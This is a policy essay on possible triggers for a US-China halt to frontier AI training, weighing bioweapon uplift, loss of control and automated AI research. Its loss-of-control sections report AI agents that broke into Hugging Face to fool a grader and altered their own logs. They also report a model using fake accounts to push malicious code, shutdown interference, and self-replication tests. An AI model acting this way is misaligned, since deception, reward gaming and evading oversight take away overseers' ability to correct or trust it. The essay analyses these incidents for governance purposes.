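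### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on uplift comes from an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main laboratory skills involved. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

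Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

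If the halt trigger had been a doubling of novices' success rate, as in the imaginary agreement at the start, the trial would not have set it off. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

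The two governments would also have to agree in advance on how to interpret an uncertain result. The pooled range includes a harmful effect, no effect and a doubling, so a government that wanted to keep training could cite the lower end and its rival the upper end.

Trials like this are also slow. The participants finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models it studied. Current models are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence of what novices could do with AI today. A trigger that depended on such a trial would probably come at least six months late.

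The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project. But a determined group could take more than the trial's eight weeks, might get much better at using AI, and might have better tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body that helped fund the trial, warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that separate tests of each would miss. Most of that software needs far less computing power to train than a frontier model, so a halt defined by training compute would probably not cover it.

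### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers judge faster because they have to choose safeguards before releasing each model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons.

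Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, had probably crossed the lower threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached the same level. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

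If negotiators had made the lower threshold a trigger for halting training, both countries might have had to stop in April. Instead, Anthropic restricted access to the model and added safeguards. It described the remaining risk of catastrophe in this category as "very low but not negligible". In its developer's opinion, then, a model can have a dangerous ability without putting the public in much danger.

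Anthropic's thresholds also allow more false alarms than a halt trigger could. The company is confident that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It is no longer confident of this for its current models, so it has strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. If the stronger safeguards are unnecessary, some biologists lose time on questions that Claude should have answered, whereas an unnecessary halt to frontier training by two governments would lose them months of progress in medicine, science and other fields. Both governments would therefore want stronger evidence before halting, and each would want to examine it for itself.

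There is some reason to distrust expert judgement here. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual success rate was about half the prediction for novices without AI and about a fifth of the prediction for those with it. Experts may overestimate or underestimate the effect of current models by just as much.

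### Scientists who evaded the blocks

Anthropic's September report describes five cases of possible biological misuse of Claude, all involving working scientists. Several had links to state programmes and used hidden routes to reach Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. The company does not name the countries or allege that anyone intended harm.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to American models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and later routed sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, a customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. In a third case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus with pandemic potential.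 Safeguards confined that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks most of the help was clerical.

None of the five cases involved a known terrorist, so they are weak evidence about the danger of AI helping terrorists. They are stronger evidence that state-linked scientists want frontier AI for biology and will make an effort to get it. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

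Anthropic cannot observe how the same projects would have gone without Claude, so it cannot measure uplift the way researchers can in a controlled trial. It also sees only the cases it detects among its own users. A careful terrorist might prefer to run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company monitors its use.

The cases are also evidence against using a real incident of misuse as the trigger. Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said that people do not announce such plans "in a comic book kind of way", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. American and Chinese officials would probably disagree about whether any of the five cases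 was an incident.

### What the same skill is worth to a state

Amodei warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that terrorists could use AI to build biological weapons. He also described a molecular machine that Claude had discovered and Anthropic had just announced, which might offer a new way of editing genes and have uses in gene therapy, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He called the discovery preliminary. A halt to AI training designed to keep terrorists from building such weapons would also delay further discoveries like this one.

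Both countries would get much of this benefit as they trained better models, but some of it depends on being ahead. If only one country had a model that could design vaccines quickly, it could protect its own people first in an epidemic. It could also protect its soldiers against a disease that threatened its enemy's soldiers, which would be a military advantage even if it did not intend to start an outbreak.

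It is less clear whether a state would want the weapon itself. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy there, points out that biological weapons can be cheap and devastating but are unpredictable and slow. A general who needs to disable an airfield today has little use for a disease that takes a week to make people ill and may then infect his own troops. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military need for it when the country had nuclear weapons.

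The Soviet Union reached the opposite conclusion. It helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons since 1975. It then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it through an organisation called Biopreparat. Anthropic cites Biopreparat as a warning about hidden intent because most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the work's real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

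The Soviet programme may not have been worth its expense, since Soviet leaders never used the weapons in a war. But leaders negotiate based on the gain they believe sole possession would bring. The American and Soviet governments had access to much the same science and disagreed about its military value, so it would be unwise to assume that Washington and Beijing now agree that the value is low.

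AI could also make biological weapons more attractive to states, which have avoided them partly because nobody can control where a disease spreads. A government that thought AI might make the effects easier to control, or provide a vaccine for its own population, would have less reason to avoid them. There is no public evidence that any model can do either, but a government may consider the possibility before such evidence exists.

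### Accusations that nobody can settle

The Biological Weapons Convention has no way to verify that its members comply, as António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, complained in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The United States and China can therefore accuse each other with little risk of being proved wrong. In annual reports, the US State Department has assessed that China once had an offensive programme and that the United States cannot tell whether China ended it. The department has also raised concerns about dual-use research at Chinese military medical institutes.

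China denies ever having developed biological weapons. Its officials have repeated Russian claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and called for international inspections of Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland that once housed the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States rejects the claims and describes the foreign laboratories as public health projects. Chinese diplomats also often point out that the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001.

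Inspectors would struggle to settle these disputes even with good access, because making a vaccine takes much the same equipment as making a biological weapon. Biopreparat's own staff often could not tell what their work was for.

Paxton expects frontier AI to deepen this suspicion. American politicians and executives, including Amodei, want to keep China from sharing in the gains of advanced AI, and some of them also say this AI could threaten humanity's survival. Paxton connects this to the security dilemma Jervis described. A Chinese official who hears both messages may suspect that the United States has a military purpose, possibly a biological one, whatever American officials say.

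If the United States shuts China out of advanced AI, a careful analyst should become only slightly more suspicious that it has a secret biological weapons programme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he starts with a 5 per cent suspicion. He thinks Washington would be 90 per cent likely to shut China out if it had such a programme, and 60 per cent likely to do so without one, to protect its commercial lead. The exclusion should then raise his suspicion to about 7 per cent. Paxton's worry depends on leaders who read much more into ambiguous signals, and there have been many such leaders. Alibek later wrote that Soviet officials had not believed Nixon when he gave up biological weapons.

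Even a 7 per cent suspicion might lead China to start precautionary research of its own. American intelligence would then find Chinese military scientists working on dangerous pathogens and conclude that China was developing biological weapons. The two countries could end up in a biological arms race that neither wanted, even though neither had a weapons programme at the start.

A halt could make this worse if it left an American company with the only model that was very good at biology. Verification would address the suspicion more directly. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would use AI to help uphold the biological weapons ban, a plan that NTI welcomed. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advises the convention's members to use the political opening rather than dwell on the proposal's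 details.

### Three ways to word the trigger

A biological trigger could be based on how much a model helps novices make weapons, how much it helps experts, or how well it can design novel biological agents. The choice would greatly affect what each state gives up.

| Wording | Terrorists who would benefit | What a state would gain by having it alone | Difficulty of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift to novices | Groups without trained scientists | Little, since it already employs experts | Needs hundreds of volunteers |
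| Uplift to experts | Groups that have recruited a scientist | Faster medicine, biodefence and perhaps weapons research | Experts are scarce, and their skills vary |
| Design of novel agents | Very few | Perhaps a weapon that its rival cannot defend against | A test could itself produce dangerous designs |

Among the weapons-related abilities that could trigger a halt, helping novices gives the least advantage to a state that is the only one to have it. A government that employs thousands of biologists gains almost nothing militarily from a model that turns an amateur into a passable technician. Terrorist groups gain far more, because most of them have no biologists. The United States and China could therefore both agree to a trigger defined by help to novices and give up little that their own weapons scientists would miss.

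Uplift to experts is much more valuable to a state than to a terrorist group, because a state has many more experts. The scientists in Anthropic's report wanted this kind of help. The wording would still cover a real danger, since one disaffected microbiologist with a good model could do more harm than a group of amateurs. But a government would be promising to stop training just as the technology became useful to its own laboratories.

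Designing novel agents is the most frightening of these abilities, and the mutual-fear test depends on how much both governments fear an ability as well as what they gain from it. If both were sure that a new pathogen would eventually reach their own people, they might both prefer that nobody could design one. A government that trusted its vaccines might not share that preference. This ability would also be hard to separate from ordinary drug research. In two of Anthropic's cases, scientists used Claude to redesign toxins, largely in search of medicines, and the same tools could have produced more harmful compounds.

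Anthropic set its thresholds on the assumption that models will be able to help with known weapons before they can design new ones. A trigger worded around novices would apply at the lower threshold and halt all frontier training, including training that might later have produced a model useful to state laboratories. Governments that wanted such a model would count this as a loss, and one that cheated on the halt might be the only one to get it.

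The categories also overlap. The assessment that put Claude Mythos Preview over the threshold for helping people with basic training also found that it could save experts substantial time. A test may measure only how much a model helps novices, but a model that crosses the test's threshold could also be useful to a state.

### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

In a video address to the Security Council on September 23, Amodei asked governments to start with less demanding, narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). France had called the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei wanted governments to then build ways to verify each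 other's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

The ban would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons with any tool, and terrorists will not sign a new treaty. The ban would also restrict only how models are used, so a laboratory could train a model with the dangerous ability as long as nobody used it to make a weapon.

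The verification that Amodei wants to follow the ban would be more valuable than the ban itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention has none. If American and Chinese experts learned to test models together for biological abilities, the two governments would have some of what they need for a credible halt trigger. But they might sign the ban, take credit for it and never agree on verification. Governments have had the convention for half a century without agreeing on how to check compliance.

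China's ambassador, Fu Cong, responded at the meeting by calling for more cooperation and for equal attention to development and security, Xinhua reported in Chinese. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. That is a poor sign for a halt, though it does not rule out a ban on AI-made biological weapons, which would not require a pause.

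### Stopping the release instead of the training

Many of the people most worried about AI and biological weapons ask for controls on the release of models. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that outside testers examine models for dangers including biological weapons, and that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The scientists who met in London that April likewise preferred safeguards and DNA screening to a training halt.

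The argument for not releasing a model is strong, since terrorists cannot use an unreleased model unless somebody steals it, and other laboratories cannot distil it. For released models, Anthropic's risk report lists several layers of protection, including classifiers that block answers in real time, monitoring of past conversations, limits on access and security for the model's parameters. These measures let most customers continue their work.

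Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep information about known weapons from novices, and it considers them robust for that purpose. They did little to stop the scientists who were working on new toxins, because the company could not block that research without also blocking useful medicine. A trigger based on AI help to novices looks easiest for states to accept, but it covers the danger that safeguards already handle fairly well. Safeguards are weaker against experts and novel agents, and states have more to gain from AI abilities in those areas and are less likely to give them up.

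Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objects that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as Common Dreams reported. His criticism of relying on the companies' goodwill is fair, but it supports regulation more than a halt, because Congress could make testing and safeguards compulsory while allowing training to continue. American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the two governments might need a shared minimum standard to stop people from taking dangerous requests to the most permissive model.

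For the most advanced biology, Anthropic recommends trusted access, in which a company checks a user's identity and institution before providing the full model. This would probably work better against terrorists than a classifier alone. But it would also let an American company decide which countries' scientists to trust, and so could produce the exclusion that Paxton thinks China may read as a threat. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, warned at the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The two governments might reduce this problem by agreeing on common rules for access, though Washington would be reluctant to give access to scientists with ties to the Chinese military.

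Some defences work no matter which AI model an attacker uses. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines screening of DNA orders with disease monitoring, better ways to trace an attack to its source, and stronger medical supply chains. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so a government has reason to pay for them even if it doubts that AI gives terrorists much help. But they take years to build, and AI models may improve faster.

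All of these alternatives except the last are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer has no account to ban. The two governments could still agree to bar companies from publishing the parameters of any model that gives novices substantial help with mass-casualty weapons. Companies would lose the benefits of publishing those models, but they could keep training them and sell controlled access.

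A training halt would add the most protection if laboratories could not keep a dangerous model secure. If thieves or foreign intelligence services regularly stole frontier models, delaying release would no longer protect anyone, and each new model would give terrorists another chance to obtain a better one. A trigger for such a halt would need evidence about both security and biology, such as a finding that a model whose parameters had already leaked substantially helped novices make biological weapons. The halt could not undo that leak, but it could give laboratories time to improve their security before they created a more dangerous model that could be stolen.

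## Loss of human control over AI as a trigger

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut it down. Withholding a model from release can keep it from terrorists, but gives much less protection against loss of control. Officials often discuss this danger together with accidents, misuse and hostile use by a rival, although in those cases people can still control the system. In an accident, such as the reported near-miss over the Chinese cargo ship, people act on a system's wrong answer but can still correct the system or switch it off. A misused system does what a criminal or terrorist wants, and a rival's military AI is feared because it does what the rival's officers want.

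Real cases are harder to classify as accidents or loss of control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests of their hacking skill. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a critic's complaint that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood "as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the letter. If that explanation was right, the incidents were accidents. If a treaty did not define "loss of control", the two governments would have this argument after an incident, when the answer would decide whether their industries had to stop training.

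### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill by setting tasks for tens of thousands of agents. It had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

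The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program graded their tasks, so that they could fool it. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on their shared message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. The models recognised, in the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

This was a partial loss of control. For several days the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. But activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended, which suggests that most of them had not escaped their time limits. The investigators did not examine a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

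### Would an uncontrolled system serve either state?

A weapon is useful to a state because the state controls it, so neither government would gain from being the only one to build an AI system that nobody controls. Because the sole-possession gain is zero or less, even a modest expected harm is enough to pass the mutual-fear test. On this argument, loss of control is the shared fear least offset by any advantage to one country.

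The weakness is that a government must decide whether to train a model that will probably be useful but might escape control. Suppose again that the damage would be 800, an invented figure, and that a model that stays under control is worth 10 to its owner. If the chance of losing control is 1 per cent, the expected harm is 8 and the expected gain is 9.9, so the government continues. If the chance is 2 per cent, the harm is 16 and the gain is 9.8, so it stops. A disagreement of one percentage point between the two countries' experts could therefore lead one government to stop training and the other to continue.

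The harm also has to reach both countries. Beijing could have treated the break-in at Hugging Face as an embarrassment for an American company, although Chinese laboratories also publish models there. Both countries fear a system that could survive and spread outside the country that built it, and no known incident has come close to that.

It is also uncertain whether both governments believe in the danger. In mid-September 2026 Trump called AI risks a "hoax", said that he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, and described efforts to limit the technology as a conspiracy, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). But later that month his treasury secretary discussed runaway agents with Chinese officials. A president who thinks control is assured would put the chance of losing it near zero, so by the calculation above he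 would keep training.

The Chinese record is more consistent. In the speech where he warned of loss of control, Xi also called for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that an AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what people can predict or control, according to AI Safety in China. China's leaders have therefore probably heard the argument from a scientist they chose to hear from, but that does not show they accept it. Neither government seems to have published an estimate of how near the danger is.

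### A sign that comes before the event

Stopping the training of other systems does little to restore control over a system that people have already lost control of. The trigger therefore has to be an earlier warning sign that testers can measure and both governments accept. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed such signs at a closed meeting in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, some wanted capability thresholds that would justify slowing or stopping development, but the thresholds were "yet to be defined". Participants also saw coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for any universal limit of this kind.

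The most detailed Chinese attempt to define such triggers comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025, the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. AI Safety in China reports that the laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these thresholds. No model crossed a red line, but a few reasoning models reached the early warning for self-replication or deception. None reached it for AI research. An official of China's main economic planning agency praised the laboratory's approach, so the work has some standing with the government. But the tested models are more than a year old, and Chinese companies' voluntary commitments still do not define the frontier risks the companies promise to prevent.

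#### Self-replication

To test for self-replication, researchers give a model access to a computer that holds the model's files, ask it to start a working copy of itself without help, and check whether the copy runs. Harder versions require the model to rent a server or pass an identity check. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an open-weight model from Meta had succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent, and declared that AI had crossed the red line for self-replication. Seven months later Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most of the models it tested below even the early-warning threshold. The two teams probably disagreed more about how hard the task should be than about what models could do.

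A model's ability to copy itself matters little if its weights are open, since people have already made thousands of copies. Its ability to keep a copy running while people try to remove it, by paying for computers and avoiding detection, matters more. A state gains almost nothing from a model that copies itself against orders, but it might want the same skill in a cyberweapon that spreads through an enemy's networks. Being the only state with this skill would therefore bring a small gain.

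#### Deception of developers

Testers look for deception by giving a model a goal, setting up a situation where honesty would hinder that goal, and comparing what the model did with what it reported. The Hugging Face agents showed evidence of deception without such a setup. At least 20 per cent of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained alterations, all of them small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader rather than people, so a trigger worded as "deceiving its developers" might not have covered them.

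Both the United States and China have reason to fear a model that deceives its own developers, even though their intelligence services would like one that can deceive foreigners. This ability is hard to test for, because a model that is good enough at deception will hide it during an evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. The danger has fallen if training explains the improvement, but if the models recognized the test, their scores no longer show how dangerous they are.

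#### Resistance to shutdown

A tester can give a model a series of tasks, warn it that the computer will switch off partway through, and watch whether it interferes with the shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, found that OpenAI's o3 model interfered in 7 of 100 runs even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour by stating plainly that the shutdown took priority over the tasks. The original result may therefore reflect confusion about instructions more than a tendency towards self-preservation.

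At Hugging Face, some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the other agents, and several crashed or ended their own runs that way. A trigger based on self-preservation could have missed these agents entirely. Like deception of developers, resistance to shutdown is hard for testers to measure, but states can easily give it up. A military might pay for a drone that keeps flying when an enemy tries to disable it, but it would not want one that ignores its own commander.

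### Automated AI research

AI already does much of the work of building better AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The danger is that models may improve faster than people can examine them, while people handle less and less of the work.

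AI's ability to speed up AI research looks like the best early warning of the four because it would come before most of the other dangerous abilities and make them arrive sooner. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic considers its threshold for this ability met when two conditions hold. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power.

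After months of measurement inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below or well above the threshold.

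Judgements about the threshold therefore differ. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Depending on whose judgement counted, a halt tied to such a threshold could have begun in July or in November, or might not have begun yet.

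Tests of individual skills may not offer a firmer number. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a 2026 commentary, the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further improvement. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated research. A company can revise its own policy when the measurements stop working, but two governments would have to renegotiate, and one of them might be days from having to stop training.

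#### The danger and the prize

Cotra estimates how much the capability would have to increase research work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributed half, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both research work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times as much research work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

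Hiring probably could not have achieved this, so the capability is extremely valuable to a state that has it alone. Suppose the leading country is seven months ahead and doubles its pace for a year while its rival does not. It would make two years of progress at the old rate, and its lead would grow to 19 months. The extra progress would extend to medicine, weapons, cyber operations and everything else that better AI improves. Even Zheng, the Chinese scientist who warned of self-improvement, acknowledged that faster deployment can give a country temporary strategic advantages.

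In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that AI will soon do all AI research by itself. Davidson thinks they only moderately support a second claim, often conflated with the first, that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The second claim depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce a further, faster improvement, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

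If this feedback is weak, automated research is mostly beneficial, because progress gets faster but people can probably keep up. If it is strong, the danger is far greater, but so is the reward for a government that trusts itself to stay in control. Evidence of strong feedback would therefore raise both the expected harm and the expected gain from being the only country with the technology, so it might not necessarily make a halt more likely. With the other three signs, by contrast, better evidence of danger makes a halt more attractive to both sides.

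Proving that the trigger had been met would also be difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Beijing would want to see that evidence before agreeing to a halt. Showing it might help Chinese laboratories speed up their research, but if it were withheld, China would be asked to stop a vital industry on an American company's word. Coe and Vaynman's problem with inspections, that the openness needed to prove compliance can help a rival, would be unusually severe here.

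Negotiators could try to restrict automated research while letting training continue. Some of the experts in London wanted to ban models from updating their own parameters as they run, but that would not affect engineers who use AI to design the next model, which seems to be the source of the current speed-up. A wider ban would have to cover ordinary programming in private offices, which inspectors would find very hard to check.

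### An incident or a test score

Negotiators could avoid arguing over thresholds by waiting for an incident. An incident such as the one at Hugging Face has a victim, dates and a story, so politicians can follow it more easily than a laboratory test score. But nobody can ensure that an incident will be frightening enough to persuade two governments and mild enough to leave them time to act.

The July break-in was apparently too mild to trigger a halt. American officials proposed an incident alert system to China about ten weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), but neither country stopped training. It also took time to establish what had happened, and a system that was copying itself across the internet would keep spreading during such a delay. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on August 26, more than six weeks after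 the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had worked at OpenAI for six days in total, and the company could redact non-public information from their report.

Even a developer that wants to find its own incidents may miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth, which had occurred seven months earlier, in records that the search had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

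Overlooking incidents is easier for a developer than finding them, and an incident-based trigger would give it a strong reason not to look. Today a company that reports a rogue agent suffers some embarrassment. If the report could shut down frontier training in two countries, the company's government might also prefer silence, especially if the agent had damaged only the company's own computers. Linking the new incident channel to a halt could therefore end reporting through it. Incidents with outside victims, as happened at Hugging Face, are harder to conceal.

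After the July break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. It is hard to imagine Washington giving Chinese experts that access to OpenAI, or Beijing giving it to American experts at a Chinese laboratory. Even a shared body of independent reviewers is some way off. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from agents inside AI companies, included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies.

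A test score comes earlier than an incident and applies to both countries before either has an accident to hide. Test scores and incidents might work best in sequence. A score above an agreed level could lead to closer monitoring of a laboratory, and a confirmed incident there could start the halt. Officials would still have to agree quickly on what had happened. That is one reason to welcome the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking beforehand.

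### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics think that the alarming incidents come from badly designed tests. OpenAI had set its agents impossible tasks, and they tried to pass anyway, which their training had probably rewarded. Their behaviour can be explained without a wish for power or survival. This is a fair reading of the motive, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face's computers. A system that will attack a stranger's computers to pass a test could do much worse to achieve a more ambitious goal.

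Sceptics can also point out that the risk is still low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

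That finding is somewhat reassuring for 2026, but if models are safe mainly because they are weak, that protection will disappear as they improve. The finding therefore supports a trigger based on capabilities rather than one that requires proof of dangerous intentions, which the available methods might not detect. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

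Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes a more hopeful view with his "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in step with capability. If laboratories could manage that, no halt would be necessary. But developers cannot yet measure safety well enough to know whether it is keeping pace. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the break-in, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, well below METR's estimate of about two times. Safety research that kept to his forecast would already be behind capability.

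The most practical objection to a halt on frontier training is that it would not stop the use of models already trained. OpenAI had already trained the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a halt would have left companies and governments free to run thousands of copies of such models, including to research the next generation. The agreement's rules for existing models would therefore have to cover their use inside laboratories as well as their storage and release.

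## Human control of nuclear launch, and why it does not supply a training trigger

American and Chinese presidents have agreed on a rule for only one AI danger, its use in nuclear launch decisions. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official account recorded the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

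The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although it comes in a paragraph about AI. Read literally, it rules out any machine that could decide to launch, including one with no AI in it. It also covers only the decision to launch. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, separates this promise from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. A government could let AI judge whether missiles are on their way without breaking the promise.

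According to the White House transcript, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before, and that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with strong AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He called the statement a step in nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, as distinct from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where. He had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry the statement forward. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

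### Earlier positions and other texts

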